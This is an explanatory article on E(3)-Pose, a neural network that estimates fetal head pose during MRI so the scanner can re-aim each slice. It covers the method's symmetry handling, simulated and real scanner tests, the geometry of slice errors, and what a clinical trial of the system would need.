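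Loosening reflection equivariance could suit an organ that is asymmetric in the same way in nearly everyone. Mirror-image hearts are rare, for example, so there is little reason for a network to treat a heart and its reflection alike. A network for the heart could keep strict rotation equivariance and loosen or drop reflection equivariance. The case for loosening is weaker for fetal tumours, which can be on either side.

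### Objects that repeat as they turn

The paper also sketches a method for objects with N-fold rotational symmetry, which look the same after 1/N of a full turn about an axis. A three-bladed propeller, for example, looks the same after a third of a turn. The team has not tested this method.

An arrow pointing at one blade would not work, because all three blades are equally correct answers. An equivariant network also could not produce such an arrow. Rotating the propeller by a third of a turn leaves the image unchanged, so the network's arrow must stay unchanged too, and only an arrow along the axis does.

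The proposed solution is to use features of order N. If the propeller has turned by an angle α about its axis, such a feature can record

cos(Nα) and sin(Nα)

Turning by another 360/N degrees adds a full 360 degrees to Nα, so neither number changes. The network would output one ordinary vector for the axis and two features of order N, each with 2N + 1 numbers. That is 17 numbers for the propeller, compared with nine for the fetal head. A larger N needs finer filter patterns, which are harder to represent on a small grid of voxels. The sketch also works only if the two ends of the axis look different, so it would not cover a plain hexagonal nut, which looks the same upside down.

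The computer could score each orientation on a grid by comparing this output with the ideal output for that orientation. For a perfect estimate, the propeller's three equivalent orientations would share the top score. Muthukrishnan and colleagues describe the scores as a likelihood over rotations, which is close to the measure of uncertainty that E(3)-Pose lacks for heads. But training the network to produce the right features would not by itself make the scores match how often it is correct. Researchers would have to check the scores against known poses before a scanner could use them to reject an estimate.

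## From the estimated pose to the next slice: simulations and scanner tests

A head pose is useful only if the scanner can act on it before the head moves again. Muthukrishnan and colleagues used a computer simulation to test aiming each new slice from the estimated pose, and this made the aim much more accurate. They have also connected the software to a real scanner and used it on pregnant women. They report on their project page that the slices followed the head's movements, but give no figures there.

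### One cycle of the loop

Before the scan starts, the software sets out where each slice should lie within the head. These planned planes, P₁, P₂ and so on, are in the head's own coordinates, so they stay the same however the fetus moves. The scanner then goes through the same cycle for every slice:

1. It takes a navigator volume and sends it to a computer.
2. The computer estimates the head pose, Tₖ, in about 0.3 seconds.
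3. The computer combines the pose with the planned plane and sends the result back.
4. The scanner takes the slice there.
5. It centres the next navigator on the head's estimated position.

The calculation in step 3 is a single multiplication:

P̃ₖ = Tₖ Pₖ

Suppose the next slice is axial and 20 mm above the centre of the brain. In the head's coordinates, its centre is at (0, 0, 20) and it faces along (0, 0, 1). If the head has turned by 30 degrees about the scanner's x axis, the offset (0, 0, 20) becomes (0, −10, 17.3) in the scanner's coordinates. If the brain's centre is at (10, −5, 40) in the scanner, the slice has to be centred at (10, −15, 57.3) and face along (0, −0.5, 0.87).

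The slice follows the navigator by one second. FireANTs, an image-alignment program that the team tested for comparison, is too slow for this gap because it takes 1.8 seconds per volume. Delaying each slice by another 0.8 seconds would add 24 seconds to a stack of 30 slices, and every pose would be older when the scanner used it. E(3)-Pose leaves about 0.7 seconds to send the volume to the computer and the new plane back to the scanner.

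According to *Self-driving Fetal Brain MRI*, another 1.5 seconds pass between the slice and the next navigator. The two intervals add up to the 2.5 seconds per slice in the team's protocol. A longer second interval would make the dark band in the navigator fainter, but each extra second would add half a minute to a stack of 30 slices and give the fetus more time to move.

Step 5 requires much less accuracy than step 4. The navigator covers a slab 120 mm thick, which leaves 20 mm on either side of a brain 80 mm across. The average position error of 3.8 mm hardly matters with that margin, but it does matter for a 3 mm slice. A system could therefore keep the head in view throughout a scan and still be too inaccurate to aim the slices.

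One bad estimate can also affect the next. If the estimated position is far off, the next navigator may cut off part of the head, leaving less anatomy from which to correct the mistake.

### What the error does to a 3 mm slice

If E(3)-Pose's average rotation error on real navigators, 9.4 degrees, goes entirely into tilting the slice, then at 40 mm from its centre the slice is out of place by

40 mm × tan(9.4°) ≈ 6.6 mm

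or more than two slice thicknesses. With the average tilt of 7.4 degrees for an error about a random axis, the displacement is 5.2 mm. It is smaller near the middle. At 7.4 degrees it stays below half a slice's thickness within about 12 mm of the centre, so a slice meant for the midline would show the middle of the brain correctly but drift off the midline towards the edges.

If every slice in the stack has the same error, the slices stay parallel and 3 mm apart. The whole stack is tilted, so an axial slice may show the left side of the brain at a different level from the right. But the stack misses tissue only at its two ends, where a few extra slices would capture it.

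An error that varies between slices opens gaps inside the stack. Suppose one slice tilts 5 degrees one way and the next tilts 5 degrees the other way. At 40 mm from the centre, this changes the distance between them by

2 × 40 mm × tan(5°) ≈ 7 mm

On one side of the brain, the two slices are 10 mm apart instead of 3 mm, so 7 mm of tissue goes unscanned unless another slice crosses it. On the other side, they intersect about 17 mm from the centre, and beyond that point they are in the wrong order.

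The average error of 9.4 degrees could come mostly from errors that are similar in every slice or from errors that vary between slices. A head of unusual shape might cause the first kind, while noise and the moving dark band would cause the second. Averaging each estimate with the last few would reduce only the varying errors, and it would make the scanner slower to follow a real turn.

### The simulated stacks

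To see how these errors add up over a whole stack, Muthukrishnan and colleagues simulated the loop on Research-Fetal test scans. They made one stack in each of the three standard directions for each of the 56 test volumes, for a total of 168 stacks. Each stack had 23 to 40 slices, depending on brain size. Before each slice, they produced an artificial navigator by blurring the research scan to 6 mm voxels and adding a dark band where the previous slice had been.

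The movements came from real fetuses in the Clinical-Young scans, which are series of volumes taken a few seconds apart. The team used an existing program to find the eyes and shoulders in each volume, corrected these points by hand, and calculated how the fetus had moved from one volume to the next. They interpolated the movements to steps of 3 seconds and applied them to the heads in the research scans. At 3 seconds per slice, a simulated stack lasts between 69 seconds and 2 minutes.

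For comparison, a "motion-blind" method aimed every slice using only the true head pose at the start, so it represents perfect initial planning with no later updates. E(3)-Pose, by contrast, had to estimate each pose from a poor image.

The team used four measures of quality. The first, the coverage gap, is the number of points on a 1 mm grid where the combined sensitivity of all the slices is zero. Because a slice has no sharp edges, the computer treats its sensitivity as a bell-shaped curve across its thickness. This test is lenient because tissue at the faint edge of a single slice counts as covered.

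A second measure, coverage irregularity, picks up such thinly covered tissue. It is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two distributions:

D = Σ p(x) ln(p(x) / u(x))

Here p(x) is the share of the stack's total coverage at point x, and u(x) is the share x would have if coverage were even. D is zero for even coverage. If one half of the brain gets three times as much coverage as the other, D is about 0.13, and if one half gets all of it, D is 0.69.

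Tilt, which the paper calls obliqueness, is the rotation between the slice's intended and actual orientations. It somewhat overstates the problem because it includes harmless rotation within the slice's plane. The last measure, slice offset, is the distance in millimetres between the centres of the intended and actual slices. It also includes sideways movement within the slice's plane, which changes only how the brain is framed.

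E(3)-Pose did significantly better than the motion-blind method on all four measures. An earlier version of the paper gives the averages and standard deviations for two of them:

| Measure | Aimed from the first pose only | Re-aimed with E(3)-Pose |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | 1.7 ± 6.9% | 0.5 ± 1.4% |
| Tilt | 31.2 ± 29.8° | 9.8 ± 8.7° |

The values may differ in the June 2026 version, but probably not by much, since E(3)-Pose's accuracy on all four datasets is the same in both versions.

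Re-aiming reduced the tilt by more than two-thirds. The coverage gap fell by about the same proportion, but it was small to begin with. Its standard deviation in the motion-blind stacks was four times the average, which suggests that most of them missed almost nothing and a few missed a great deal. Based on these figures, the typical stack would benefit mainly from straighter slices, although in Ouyang's article Muthukrishnan stresses the gaps: "If you have coverage gaps, you can't see critical regions."

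The remaining tilt of 9.8 degrees is close to the 9.4-degree error on real navigators, so the artificial navigators seem to have been about as difficult as real ones. Tracking did not fully correct every stack. In one of three examples the team illustrated, the slices were still tilted by 25 degrees and missed 3% of the brain, compared with 94 degrees and 4% for the method that ignores motion.

The simulation probably overstates the benefit for a typical patient. The team deliberately took the movements from fetuses at 18 to 23 weeks, which have more room to turn, and applied them to heads with an average age of about 29 weeks. With an average tilt of 31 degrees, many of the motion-blind stacks would be useless. When Xiao and colleagues used movements from fetuses at 25 to 35 weeks, only about a third of their simulated stacks failed. The shoulders can also move separately from the head,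 and any mistake in marking them would look like extra movement.

In other ways the simulation was too easy for E(3)-Pose. The simulated head has one pose per cycle, so it apparently keeps still during the second between the navigator and the slice. On a real scanner, a turn during that second would add to the error, and movement during the slice readout would blur the slice. Both methods also took 3 seconds per slice in the simulation, although a stack without navigators could be faster.

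The simulation also doesn't include a technologist who notices a bad stack and takes another. It therefore supports only the conclusion that re-aiming beats a fixed plan when the fetus moves a lot. It cannot show how much time re-aiming would save in a hospital.

### Connecting the software to a scanner

The real system consists of a 3-tesla Siemens scanner and a laptop with a graphics processor. The scanner sends each navigator to a server program on the laptop, which runs the networks and returns the position and angle for the next slice. Paul Wighton, a co-author of the 2026 scanner abstract, had already worked on software tools for changing a scan's field of view during the scan.

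Muthukrishnan told Ouyang that making software run on a scanner was "a different beast" from training a model. The software crashed repeatedly during development, and the accuracy tests don't measure whether it runs reliably and on time. A correct pose is useless if it arrives late, and a crash during an examination could waste more time than repeating several stacks. A hospital would need to know how often the whole system fails as well as how often the network is wrong.

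The team has sought to re-aim slices since at least 2025, when Muthukrishnan and colleagues described pose estimation in an abstract as a way to adjust the imaging plane during the scan. Their 2026 abstract evaluates a simpler step, re-centring the navigator on the head. The project page *E(3)-Pose* shows the centre of the navigator closely following the moving head in two fetuses, at 31 and 28 weeks.

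Re-centring needs only the head's position, which comes from the U-Net, so it does not use the rotation network. These results show that the laptop and scanner can exchange data in time, but they do not test the symmetry methods that distinguish E(3)-Pose.

In the team's later work, the scanner shifts and turns the slices to follow the head. *Self-driving Fetal Brain MRI* reports that in preliminary experiments on pregnant women, the slices followed the head's movements accurately, and the stacks were less affected by movement than stacks taken without correction.

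This is important progress because the complete loop has run on patients. But the team describes the results only in words and doesn't give the number of fetuses or the size of the improvement. The comparison is also hard to interpret without more detail, since a fetus may move much more during one stack than the next. Taking several stacks of each kind in alternating order would largely solve this problem.

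The team could use slice-to-volume registration, which already helped to label the Navigators dataset, to get the missing values for tilt, offset and coverage of every real stack. The method has errors, but it should easily detect an improvement from 31 degrees to 10.

### Fewer visits and earlier diagnoses

There is good evidence that technologists often repeat stacks within a session, and better aim could plausibly reduce this. A shorter session would be welcome. Muthukrishnan recalls shadowing a radiologist at Boston Children's Hospital and seeing how frustrating the scans were for both radiologist and patient. Ouyang's article raises the further hope that E(3)-Pose will spare families repeat hospital visits, but these depend on how often a whole session fails and whether the hospital calls the woman back, and the E(3)-Pose study did not measure either.

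Earlier diagnosis is a more distant prospect. Doctors usually order the MRI after a suspicious ultrasound, so a better-aimed scan cannot make them suspect a problem sooner. It could speed up the diagnosis if the first MRI succeeded where it would otherwise have failed. It might also make MRI more useful at 18 to 23 weeks, when the fetus moves more, but the Navigators dataset includes no fetus younger than 26 weeks.

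Muthukrishnan and colleagues suggest another way to detect problems early, without aiming the scanner. They cite evidence that patterns of fetal movement correlate with neurodevelopmental disorders and complications in the womb. E(3)-Pose could measure head movements in existing series of scans, such as those in Clinical-Young. However, a correlation across many fetuses may be too weak to diagnose an individual fetus, and errors of several degrees could hide small movements or create false ones.

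Nobody has yet compared diagnoses made with and without E(3)-Pose. MRI was already 93% accurate in the MERIDIAN study, so there is little room to improve diagnostic accuracy.

Researchers had similar hopes before E(3)-Pose. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists an earlier project that planned to place navigators between slices and update each slice's position and tilt. Its investigators hypothesised that their methods would "radically improve" the quality and success rates of scans while reducing discomfort and cost, but this remains unproven.

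### A trial that could test the hopes

A publicly registered study could supply some of the evidence. Veeva's *Fetal MRI acquisition and sequence development* describes a plan to test automatic positioning and scanning methods that resist movement in 60 pregnant women. The contact is André van der Kouwe, another co-author of the 2026 scanner abstract. Syfrah lists what appears to be the same study and says the researchers will compare a modified scanning method with an existing one in women who are 13 to 40 weeks pregnant. Neither listing mentions E(3)-Pose by name. Because the study has a single group of participants, it is better suited to comparing images than to showing whether patients benefit.

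A fair test of E(3)-Pose would compare it with what hospitals do now, where the technologist is free to plan a stack again. Each woman could have both kinds of scan in random order, and radiologists could judge the stacks without knowing which method produced them. Sara Neves Silva and colleagues have evaluated their automatic planning in a similar way. AuntMinnie's *ISMRM* reports that their system completed the scan in 18 of 22 fetuses and scored 2.53 out of 5 for planning, compared with 2.6 for experts.

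The main result should be the time needed to get one acceptable stack in each direction. Counting only failed stacks would favour E(3)-Pose, because it would ignore the time its navigators add to every stack. A third group of stacks, planned automatically from a single pose, would show whether re-aiming every slice is worth the extra time.

Such a trial need not be very large. If 25% of conventional stacks fail and re-aiming cuts this to 10%, about 100 stacks of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Sixty women with three stacks of each kind would provide 180 of each, although these would count for somewhat less than 180 independent stacks because stacks from the same woman are related.

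Showing that diagnosis improves would be much harder. To detect a rise in accuracy from 93% to 96% with the same certainty, a trial would need about 900 women in each of two groups, roughly three times MERIDIAN's total. Researchers would also have to check every diagnosis after birth or by post-mortem examination. Scanning every woman with both methods would reduce the number needed, but radiologists would have to read the two sets of images separately. The same trial could count return visits if it followed the women until birth.

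The choice of patients matters as much as their number. Muthukrishnan and colleagues plan to study a larger and more varied group than the nine volunteers in Navigators. A trial would need to include fetuses at around 20 weeks and some with one-sided abnormalities. It should also record any stacks that tracking made worse.

Longer scans need some justification too. In *Pediatric and Fetal MRI*, Siemens Healthineers notes that MRI has not been established as safe for fetuses and that the responsible physician must weigh its benefits against those of other imaging. The navigators should add little heat. The energy of a radio pulse of a given shape and length rises with the square of its flip angle, so a 5-degree pulse deposits about 0.3% as much energy as a 90-degree one. The larger drawback is probably the extra time on the table, which re-aiming would have to make up for by avoiding repeat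 scans.
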